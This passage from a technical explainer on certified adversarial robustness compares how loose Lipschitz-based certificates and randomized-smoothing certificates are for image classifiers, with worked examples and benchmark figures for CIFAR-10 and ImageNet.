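For changes of size up to 0.1 around the input (1, −1, 0), the first unit receives between 2.7 and 3.3, so its output stays at the cap of 1. The second receives between −2.2 and −1.8, so its output stays at 0. Only the third unit's output varies, and its weight is 1. The same happens in the second layer, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. In this neighbourhood, a certificate based on the global bound would be more than fifteen times too small.

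The gain on a real network was smaller. For one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), Huang and colleagues certified 51.0% of the test images with the global bound and 54.3% with the local one. The network classified 64.8% correctly under a 100-step PGD attack, so the local bound closed 3.3 of the 13.8 percentage points between the accuracy certified with the global bound and the accuracy under attack. When they applied the local bound to a network that others had trained with a global bound, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from training with the local bound. The local bound also takes more computation, because the spectral norms have to be recalculated for every input.

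### Slack from the worst direction

The Lipschitz constant measures how fast the scores change in their fastest direction, which need not be the direction that changes the answer. Suppose a network has two scores, 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂. Changing x₁ moves both scores equally, so the lead of one over the other depends only on x₂ and changes by 2 per unit. But the constant for the two scores together is 10√2, so the formula's bound on how fast the lead can shrink is 20 per unit, and the certified radius is ten times too small.

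Certifiers can remove this slack by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, as Leino and colleagues do in a tighter version of their certificate. In the example, that constant is 2 and the radius is exact.

A different kind of slack remains after this correction. For example, suppose a classifier has the single score max(x₁, x₂) and outputs "positive" when the score is above zero. The score never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, and at (3, 4) it is 4, so the certified radius is 4. But an attacker must bring both coordinates down to zero or less to change the output. The nearest point where that happens is the origin, at a distance of 5, so the true radius is 5.

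If the attacker lowers only x₂, the score falls by 1 per unit until x₂ drops below 3, when x₁ becomes the larger number and the score stops falling. On the straight path to the origin, the score falls by only 0.8 per unit. Using a local Lipschitz constant doesn't tighten the certificate, because the steepest slope is 1 near every input. Brau and colleagues show more generally that the certificate underestimates the distance to the boundary wherever the score grows more slowly than that distance.

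### Fixing the constant by design

Engineers can avoid estimating the constant after training by building the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1. The product of these constants is then also at most 1, and the network is called *1-Lipschitz*.

Rescaling an existing network does not improve its certificates. Béthune and colleagues note that dividing all the scores by L produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same answers. But it also divides the margins by L, so the certificates do not change. Scaling each layer to a spectral norm of 1 does not tighten them either. The two layers in the earlier example would become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1), which together multiply every input by 0.25. The Lipschitz bound would be 1 and the true constant 0.25, so the certificate would still be four times smaller than the true constant allows.

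The product of the weight matrices' norms is exact when the matrices are *orthogonal*, like rotations and reflections. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so no layer can shrink a change that another has stretched. The functions between the layers also matter, because a ReLU removes changes to negative numbers. Designers usually replace the ReLU with a function that preserves the size of small changes, such as the absolute value or MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs.

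Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of keeping weights orthogonal. One adds a penalty to the training objective, proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when W is orthogonal. Training trades this penalty off against classification errors, so the weights end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and the certifier must still bound the finished network's Lipschitz constant.

Another method, parameterization, lets training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and uses a fixed formula to turn θ into an orthogonal W. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. If θ is a 2 by 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains one free number, and W is a rotation by that number in radians, whatever values training gives θ. The drawback is that the formula has to be evaluated for every layer at every training step.

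The last method, manifold optimization, changes the optimizer. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to W, which would break orthogonality. Manifold optimization instead starts with an orthogonal W and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so W stays orthogonal.

### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz-certified networks had no more than 32 million parameters until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a 1-Lipschitz design to between one and two billion. It uses manifold optimization, which normally requires a computationally intensive matrix exponential at each step. Large networks train with small steps, so *LipNeXt* replaces the exponential with the first few terms of its series. For the smallest steps it uses I + A + A²/2, where A describes the rotation. The small errors from the omitted terms build up, so *LipNeXt* resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after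 each pass through the training data.

Image networks normally combine information from neighbouring positions with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of values across the image), with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of learned convolutions. Each block applies an orthogonal matrix to the channels, shifts some of them by one position, and applies the matrix's inverse. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the channels. Near the end of the network, a pooling layer replaces each channel with its ℓ2 norm, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

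According to Hu and colleagues, the design outperforms earlier Lipschitz-based networks on most standard measures. But orthogonal layers remove only the slack from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. The guarantee can still be loose because the score may fall more slowly than the maximum rate on the way to the decision boundary.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt uses ideas from transformers, the networks behind most current language models, but leaves out their central component, attention. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. It computes the weights from products of the tokens, so changing a token changes both the weights and the values being averaged.

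The smallest possible case has two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, with all learned weights equal to 1. The new value of the first token is

(e^(a·a)·a + e^(a·b)·b) / (e^(a·a) + e^(a·b))

At a = 0, the two weights are equal and the output is b/2. At that point, the output changes with a at a rate of 1/2 + b²/4, which is 25.5 when b is 10 and 2,500.5 when b is 100. Since b can be as large as we like, no single L bounds this rate for every input.

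Brau and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the constant finite, but potentially very large. Other designs replace the dot product with a squared distance between tokens, which also gives a finite constant, but the bound gets looser as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

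### Training for margins, and what it costs

With L fixed at 1, the certified radius depends only on the margin. A network can satisfy the constraint and still produce margins close to zero, so its certified radii will be correct but too small to be useful. Training must therefore reward large margins.

To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.2 between its top two scores. Leino and colleagues build this requirement into training by adding an extra class that means "not certified". In its simplest form, the extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.9, the extra class scores 1.1 and wins. Since "not certified" is never the right label, training pushes the network to widen the margin.

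Training can enlarge a Lipschitz network's certified radii only up to a limit. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network outputs a single score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and a cat picture and a dog picture are at distance 1 from each other. Their scores can differ by at most 1, so if the network classifies both correctly, the two certified radii add up to at most 1. Training has to divide this distance between the two pictures, and if the classes overlap, the network may have to misclassify some pictures to get larger radii on others.

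Béthune and colleagues show that the temperature of the training loss controls this trade-off. This number multiplies the scores before the loss is calculated. A high temperature favours accuracy, and a low one favours large average certificates. At the low extreme, the network with the largest average certificate can be barely more accurate than guessing, even when the classes do not overlap.

They also dispute the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks cannot represent complicated decision boundaries. The constraint limits the slope of the score, but the score can still cross zero along an arbitrarily intricate boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on photographs with random labels, which it could only memorize.

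Some designs do lose expressive power, however. Brau and colleagues report that ordinary stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot even represent the absolute value function without losing slope somewhere. Networks with sorting units and ReLU networks with suitable shortcut connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. As far as Brau and colleagues know, it is an open question whether this extends to functions with many outputs, such as the score lists of most classifiers.

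In practice the usual problem has been underfitting, where a network cannot fit its training images. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, report that adding layers to an earlier design soon stopped helping, and suspect that looseness in the layer bounds compounds with depth. This looseness would harm the model as well as the certificate. If the bound is four times too large, training must flatten the network until its true Lipschitz constant is a quarter of what the certificate requires. Some of the looseness then lowers accuracy, and comparing the certificate with an attack on the finished network will not reveal that loss.

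Lipschitz-constrained networks do not always underfit. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged LipNeXt, its accuracy on unaltered images kept rising while its certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to overfitting on small datasets, and adding artificially generated training images raised both accuracies.

### A Lipschitz certificate with no slack

For some functions the certificate is exact. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary between two classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. This *signed distance function* is 1-Lipschitz, because moving an input by some distance cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than that. The certified radius is |f(x)|, which is the true radius by definition. Béthune and colleagues add that an attacker can reach the boundary in one step whose length equals the certified radius, by moving along the slope of f toward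 the boundary.

We can tighten the certificate for the score max(x₁, x₂) by replacing the score with √(x₁² + x₂²) where both numbers are positive and leaving it unchanged everywhere else. The classifier gives the same answers as before, but at (3, 4) the score and the certified radius are now both 5. The slack came from the score function, since the decision boundary is unchanged.

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, extends this construction to any number of classes. Give the predicted class a score equal to the distance to the boundary, and every other class a score of zero. If two inputs get different answers, the line between them must cross the boundary somewhere, so their two distances to the boundary add up to no more than the distance between them. It follows that the difference between any two scores has a constant of at most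 1, and the certificate based on that difference is exact. (The formula with √2 would still give a radius 1.41 times too small.)

So if different classes lie more than 2ε apart, some function classifies every input correctly and certifies all of them at radius ε. Leino and colleagues had earlier proved that if a two-class network's local Lipschitz constants can certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier gives the same answers on those inputs and can certify them all with its global Lipschitz constant.

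None of this contradicts the NP-completeness of exact verification, because the theorem of Katz and colleagues concerns a given network, while Leino lets the designer choose another function with the same boundary. Leino does not claim that such a function is easy to find. Brau and colleagues note that a smooth score whose slope is exactly 1 around the boundary equals the signed distance near it, which gives designers a training target.

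The more serious obstacle is that ordinary networks, such as ReLU and MinMax networks, are *piecewise linear*, meaning they consist of flat pieces joined at edges. The points at a fixed distance from a corner in the boundary form an arc, but a piecewise-linear score can only approximate an arc with short straight segments. Leino proves that for some boundaries no piecewise-linear network has an exact Lipschitz certificate, even if the network's Lipschitz constant is known exactly.

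Corners loosen the certificate more in high dimensions. Leino considers a corner of the decision boundary where d perpendicular faces meet, as with a score like max(x₁, …, x_d), and the box of width ε just outside it. The certificate fails at radius ε throughout the box, but only the points within ε of the corner are that close to the boundary. By his formula, those points fill 79% of the box in two dimensions and about 0.25% in ten, so almost all of the failures in the ten-dimensional box are unnecessary.

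More hidden units can round off the corners. In a two-dimensional experiment, Leino generated data that curved around a right-angled corner. Two hidden units were enough to draw a boundary at which every data point was robust, but certifying nearly all of the points took 200. Training gave the smaller networks a boundary with a blunter corner. Leino cautions that this toy case is hard to extrapolate to real networks. He also points out that extra units may not help with every new image, because training rounds off corners only where they affect training images. A new image near another corner may be robust but impossible to certify.

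He suggests using curved activation functions instead. LipNeXt's blocks are piecewise linear, and its only curved component is its ℓ2 pooling layer. Brau and colleagues interpret randomized smoothing as another kind of Lipschitz constraint. It avoids the restriction altogether, because averaging over noise rounds off the corners of any network.

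## Why is the bound of Cohen et al. both tight and loose?

A Lipschitz network gets its guarantee from restrictions on how it is built, but randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the class with the most votes, and this smoothed classifier is provably robust. The certified radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved for it in 2019 is tight in the sense that no larger radius can be proved from the votes alone. It can still be much smaller than a particular model's true robust radius, because many classifiers could have produced the same votes and the bound has to hold for the least robust of them.

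### From noisy votes to a radius

Smoothing starts with a base classifier f, usually a neural network. To classify an input x, the system makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every number in each copy, and runs f on all of them. The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the engineers choose. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

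The guarantee applies to g, not f. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 by 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, while the certified radii at that noise level stay below 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a small δ the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much. The certificate bounds how much they can change.

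Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f outputs A with probability p on noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier still outputs A at x + δ if f outputs A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Since p is all we know about f, we look for the worst case, which is the classifier that outputs A least often around x + δ among all those that output A with probability p around x.

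That classifier has to assign A to a region containing a share p of the noise around x. To do badly after the move, it should choose places where the noise around x + δ is thin compared with the noise around x. The ratio between the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows steadily in that direction. So the worst classifier assigns A to everything on the side away from δ, up to the point where the share reaches p, and assigns B to the rest. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, which makes it a linear classifier. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the most powerful statistical test.)

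Along any single direction the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28. The worst classifier's boundary must then be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input toward the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces that distance by ‖δ‖, and the share of votes for A becomes

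Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above one half exactly when the expression inside the brackets is positive, so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25, a vote share p of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58. Each radius is computed for the worst classifier with that p, so it is sound for every other classifier with the same p.

With more than two classes, the same argument gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the top class's share and p_B is the runner-up's. p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and substituting that maximum gives the two-class formula.

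### Nobody can certify more from the votes

Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that this radius, R, cannot be improved without further information. For every change δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the observed vote shares around x but gives a different smoothed answer at x + δ. The worst linear classifier is an example, which proves the theorem. A certifier that returned a larger radius would be wrong about that classifier, which it cannot rule out from the votes. The theorem also rules out certifying any larger region that contains the ball of radius R.

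In the notation of an earlier section, R equals r(I), the smallest true radius consistent with the information the certifier uses, which here is only the vote shares. Two earlier certificates for Gaussian smoothing, from Lecuyer et al. and Li et al., did not reach this limit, so the smoothed classifier was provably always more robust than they guaranteed.

Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the certificate applies to any classifier without modification because it depends only on p. This is also why it can be loose, since two models with the same p get the same radius, however different their decision boundaries are.

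For a linear base classifier, the bound is exact. The classifier in the first section had weights (3, 4) and a true radius of 4 at the input (3, 4). Smoothing doesn't change its answers, because a Gaussian always has more than half of its mass on the same side of a flat boundary as its centre. With σ = 2, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so p = Φ(2) = 0.977 and R = 2 × 2 = 4. With σ = 4, it is one standard deviation away, so p = Φ(1) = 0.841 and R = 4 × 1 = 4, which again equals the true radius.

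### Three classifiers with the same votes

Now suppose the base classifier returns A only inside a slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries, each 1.645σ from x. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so p = 0.90 and the certified radius is 1.28σ.

To find the true radius, move the input a distance t toward one of the boundaries. With t measured in units of σ, the share of votes for A is

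Φ(1.645 − t) − Φ(−1.645 − t)

This falls to one half at t ≈ 1.64, so the true radius is 1.64σ. The certificate covers 78% of that radius because it must also hold when the missing 10% of votes all lie on one side of x, beyond a single boundary at 1.28σ. In the slab, 5% lie on each side, so each boundary is farther away.

The true radius is only the distance in the worst direction. An attacker who moves along the slab instead of across it never changes the smoothed answer. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 independent directions along the slab, where no change of any size succeeds, and only one across it, where the attack works.

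The slack can be much larger than this. For example, a base classifier might predict B in a thin slab around x, with a half-width of 0.126σ, and A everywhere else. About 10% of the noisy copies of x land in the slab, so p is again 0.90 and R is again 1.28σ. Moving the input never increases that share, so the smoothed classifier predicts A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

| Where the base classifier answers A | p | Certified radius | True radius |
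|---|---|---|---|
| On one side of a flat boundary 1.28σ away | 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| Inside a slab of half-width 1.645σ | 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| Outside a slab of half-width 0.126σ | 0.90 | 1.28σ | Unlimited |

Cohen and colleagues use a construction like the thin slab to prove that a smoothed classifier can have an infinite true radius and a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero. Tightness in the sense of their second theorem therefore does not limit an individual model's slack, which has to be measured.

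### A test of the slack on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested how often an attack succeeds when it can go beyond the certified radius. They used a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took images that the classifier got right and certified at some radius R, then ran an attack based on projected gradient descent within 1.5R and within 2R. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images at 1.5R and on 53% at 2R.

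The true radius is at most twice the certified radius for at least 53% of the certified images, and at most 1.5 times the certified radius for at least 17%. That is fairly tight for a certificate that uses only the network's votes.

The other 47% are harder to interpret. Their true radii may exceed 2R, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples that were there.

Smoothed classifiers are hard to attack because the attacker has to estimate from noisy copies of the input which way to move it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, showed that an attack's success depends heavily on its objective. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximizing the average of the network's losses on the noisy copies, but found such attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead average the network's predicted probabilities and compute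 one loss from that average.

The order matters because the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If a change lowers that probability on one noisy copy from 1% to 0.01%, the loss on that copy rises by 4.6. The first objective rewards this change heavily, even though the copy was already voting for the wrong class. The change hardly affects the average probability, so the second objective favors changing copies whose votes can still flip.

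Against Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, the improved attack was weaker than a plain attack on the base network when it used only one noisy copy of the input per step. Using more copies, up to about 128, made it stronger and brought the observed accuracy closer to the certified accuracy. Some of the gap between the two was therefore due to weak attacks rather than the certificate.

### What sampling costs

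The formula for R needs p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues' certifier estimates it by sampling. It first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. Then it classifies n new copies, normally 100,000, counts how many are assigned to that class, and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. This bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. The certifier uses the bound in place of p in the formula, or abstains if the bound is not above one half.

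This adds a second kind of slack, which is small for ordinary vote shares. If the classifier assigns 90,000 of 100,000 copies to A, the lower bound on p is about 0.897, and the certified radius drops only from 1.28σ to about 1.27σ.

It becomes severe when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose f answers A everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite and all n votes are for A. The certifier cannot conclude that p is 1, since a classifier with p slightly below 1 would often produce the same result. The probability of n unanimous votes is pⁿ, and this reaches α when p = α^(1/n). That value is the lower bound, and the largest radius the certifier can ever return is

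R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.99993 and R_max is about 3.8σ.

More samples raise the limit very slowly:

| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

By the same formula, a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million votes for each image.

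With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of ImageNet test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, but none at 1.0, because the largest radius they could certify was 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. A plot of certified accuracy against radius therefore slopes down gradually and then drops straight to zero. The number of noise samples causes this drop, and the model may be robust well beyond that radius.

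The confidence level matters much less. Making α a thousand times smaller, one in a million, lowers the limit from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. (Whether 99.9% is confidence enough depends on the application, which a later section takes up.)

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) calls this computing time structural, because the certifier estimates p from scratch for every input. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close to call. An attacker can provoke such abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than R may leave A only just ahead of B. A small sample will then often fail to establish the winner, even though the smoothed answer has not changed.

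### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

Cohen and colleagues put no constraint on the base network, and they describe certificates from global Lipschitz bounds as "very loose on expressive networks". *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) later supported this description with measurements of a 110-layer network trained on noisy images. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave a bound of almost 10 billion, while searching for the steepest slope near actual inputs gave about 19.

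Yet smoothing imposes a Lipschitz constraint of its own. Let p(x) be the probability that f answers A on a noisy copy of x, and define the score

h(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x))

For any base classifier, h changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. In the two-class case, the smoothed classifier's answer changes when p falls to one half, where h is zero. Dividing the score by its Lipschitz constant, as in the previous section, gives a certified radius of h(x)/(1/σ) = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the radius Cohen et al. derived.

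*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that, for a given value of p at x, the base classifier whose p changes fastest there is again linear. Its p changes at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹ multiplies small changes in p by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the φ terms cancel and Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of 1/σ.

Without the rescaling by Φ⁻¹, the certificate would be much weaker. The same appendix shows that p itself changes by at most about 0.80/σ per unit of distance. With p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, that constant certifies a radius of only 0.50σ instead of 1.28σ, and it can never certify more than 0.63σ. A single constant for p has to cover the fastest possible change, which occurs when the vote is close. Rescaling accounts for the fact that p can change only slowly when the vote is nearly unanimous.

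Like a Lipschitz network's certificate, this one is also loose because the score can fall more slowly than the maximum rate. In the slab of half-width 1.645σ, h is 1.28 at the centre, where its slope is zero. It falls by 0.65 over the first σ toward a boundary and by the remaining 0.63 over the next 0.64σ. The certificate is calculated as if h fell at a rate of 1/σ along the whole path, but h comes close to that rate only in the last part.

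The comparison does not extend to the source of the constant, which in smoothing is the noise rather than restrictions on the layers. The constant is therefore known before training and holds even if the base classifier f has no finite Lipschitz constant. The restriction falls instead on g, which can only be an average of f over a wide cloud of noisy copies of the input. More noise makes g smoother but also removes detail that f needs. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen et al. were 67% accurate on unaltered images with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0.

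The theorem places no constraints on the base classifier, but not every network yields a useful guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy degrades sharply if the base network was trained only on clean images. Such a network's answers fluctuate under noise, so p is low and the certified radius is small or zero. Engineers therefore train the base network on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. With the formula for R unchanged, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10.

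Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also gives a weaker guarantee and takes more computation. The certificate holds only with a stated probability and requires thousands of runs of the network, because h depends on p, which the certifier can only estimate.

### Adding a second noise distribution

Cohen and colleagues' second theorem applies to certifiers that use only the vote shares under one kind of noise. A certifier that uses more information can rule out the worst-case linear classifier and return a larger radius.

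*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtains the extra information by also measuring how often the base classifier is correct under a second noise distribution. Its certificate has to hold only for classifiers that match both measured frequencies.

The slab of half-width 1.645σ shows how much a second noise distribution can help. Suppose this distribution is the original noise restricted to the slab. The base classifier then answers A every time. The slab contains 90% of the original noise, and A's total share is also 90%, so the classifier can't answer A anywhere else. Together, these two figures determine the classifier except on regions where the noise has zero probability of landing. The certified radius therefore rises from 1.28σ to the true 1.64σ.

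Li and colleagues prove this in general for two classes. If the second distribution covers exactly the region where the base classifier predicts one of the classes, the certificate equals the true radius. Nobody knows that region for a neural network, so in practice Li and colleagues use simpler distributions, such as noise with a smaller standard deviation or noise cut off beyond a certain length.

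They were also trying to overcome a weakness of smoothing on large images. Standard smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius R that stays about the same as images get larger. The ℓ∞ radius that follows from it is R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, so it shrinks. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about two thirds of one brightness step.

Li and colleagues prove that double sampling can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough, which would be nearly 8σ on such images. The proof requires a modified form of Gaussian noise and a base classifier that is always right on the shorter noise samples. However, a finite number of samples cannot establish that the classifier is always right, and they found that sampling error quickly suppresses the radius's growth with √d.

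Li and colleagues found moderate gains in their experiments. They compared the two certificates on the same networks with the same total of 100,000 samples, split evenly between the two distributions for double sampling. For networks trained on noisy ImageNet images, certified accuracy rose from 13.7% to 18.7% at a radius of 2.0, but only from 47.0% to 48.4% at a radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rose from 4.1% to 6.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, combined with the strongest training methods and the standard certificate, did as well as their method or slightly better.

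### Using the smoothness of the base classifier

The worst linear classifier switches from A to B abruptly at its boundary. A base classifier with a known Lipschitz constant cannot do that. If its score for A changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, it needs a distance of at least 0.25 to fall from 1 to 0. Delattre and colleagues use this fact to exclude the abrupt switch and derive a larger radius. (The system must average the network's scores for this, because counting votes would bring the abrupt switch back.)

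With a constant of 4 and σ = 0.12, their formula limits the slope of h near the decision boundary to about 7.0, compared with the usual limit of 1/σ, which is 8.3. The advantage is greatest when the vote is close and disappears when σ is large or the classifier is very confident.

A guarantee would need a proven bound on the base network's constant near the input, but Delattre and colleagues could only estimate that constant, using the kind of search for steep slopes described above. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy calculated from these estimates was closer to the accuracy under a 40-step attack than the standard certified accuracy was. They say this explains part of the gap but is not a certificate. They add that the observed accuracy was probably somewhat too high, because their attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

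### Better confidence intervals

Delattre and colleagues' other improvement, which concerns the sampling loss, is sound. The two-class formula assumes that every vote not cast for the top class goes to a single other class. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has only 10%, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.25σ, whereas the formula with p_A and p_B gives 0.77σ.

The full formula requires an upper bound on every rival class's share, and all the bounds must hold at once. The standard correction divides the permitted error α among the classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million, which widens the intervals and removes some of the benefit.

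Delattre and colleagues therefore merge most of the classes into one group. An upper bound on the group's total share is also an upper bound on each member's share, so the certificate stays valid. The method uses a small preliminary sample to identify the winning class and the runner-up. If the merged group has more votes than the runner-up, the method removes the group's largest classes and treats them separately. This usually leaves three to five groups, so the method divides α by about four instead of 1,000.

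On ImageNet, this approach did well at small radii, like the older two-class formula, and at large radii, like the older full formula, with no extra runs of the network. It did not account for the whole gap between certified and observed robustness, so Delattre and colleagues also examined the smoothness of the base classifier.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Raising σ increases the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) until the added noise lowers p too far, and that point differs between images. With heavy noise, p may stay high for a clear photograph of a large object but not for a faint one. Standard smoothing uses the same σ for every image.

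Simply choosing the best σ at each input would break the proof. The certificate compares the votes at x with the votes at x + δ under the same noise, but an attacker might move the input to a point where the system picks a different σ.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant in the neighbourhood of the input. If the choice of σ cannot change within a distance R_σ of the input, and the standard certificate at that σ gives a radius R_c, then the certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. The proof uses the Lipschitz property of h. Earlier work had shown that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary very little.

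The system uses smoothing twice. One smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies that choice within a radius R_σ. Another classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies the answer within a radius R_c. The image gets the smaller of the two radii, so if R_σ is 0.8 and R_c is 1.2, its certified radius is 0.8. Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, so the overall confidence is still 1 − α, as in standard smoothing. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

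Strictly speaking, this does not tighten the bound for a given smoothed classifier. It uses information about the input to build a different one, which may have larger radii to certify. On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for every image | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
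| σ = 1.0 for every image | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

The chosen noise gives useful certificates over the whole range, which no fixed σ in the table does. But at radii up to 1.0, some fixed σ does better. The comparison also favours the new method, because Sun and colleagues fine-tuned its classifier but not the fixed-noise ones. Without the fine-tuning, the best fixed σ did better at every radius in the table.

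On ImageNet, some fixed σ certified more images than the chosen noise at every reported radius, even against the fine-tuned system. At a radius of 1.0, σ = 0.5 certified 52.4% of the images, compared with 48.0% for the chosen noise. At 2.0, σ = 1.0 certified 24.0%, compared with 17.0%. An engineer who knows in advance which radius matters can therefore do better by picking one noise level for it. The chosen noise is more useful when a single system must provide certificates at both small and large radii.

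## How large is the gap in practice, and what makes it up?

On CIFAR-10, the top model on the main public leaderboard classifies 73.7% of test images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best certified accuracy at that radius in a benchmark of certified training is 35.4%. These figures are 38 percentage points apart, but they belong to different models. The certified model classifies 36.0% correctly under attack, so its own gap is less than one point.

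### Current scores

The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model. The leading network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. The network dates from 2024, as do the newest of the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) counts on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

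In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained one seven-layer network with six certified training methods, tuned each method, and ran the same verifier on all the results. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 was 35.41%, from MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted mix of the loss on adversarial examples and the loss calculated from interval bounds. All six methods use interval bounds, so a different kind of network may hold a higher score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports further gains for interval-based methods.

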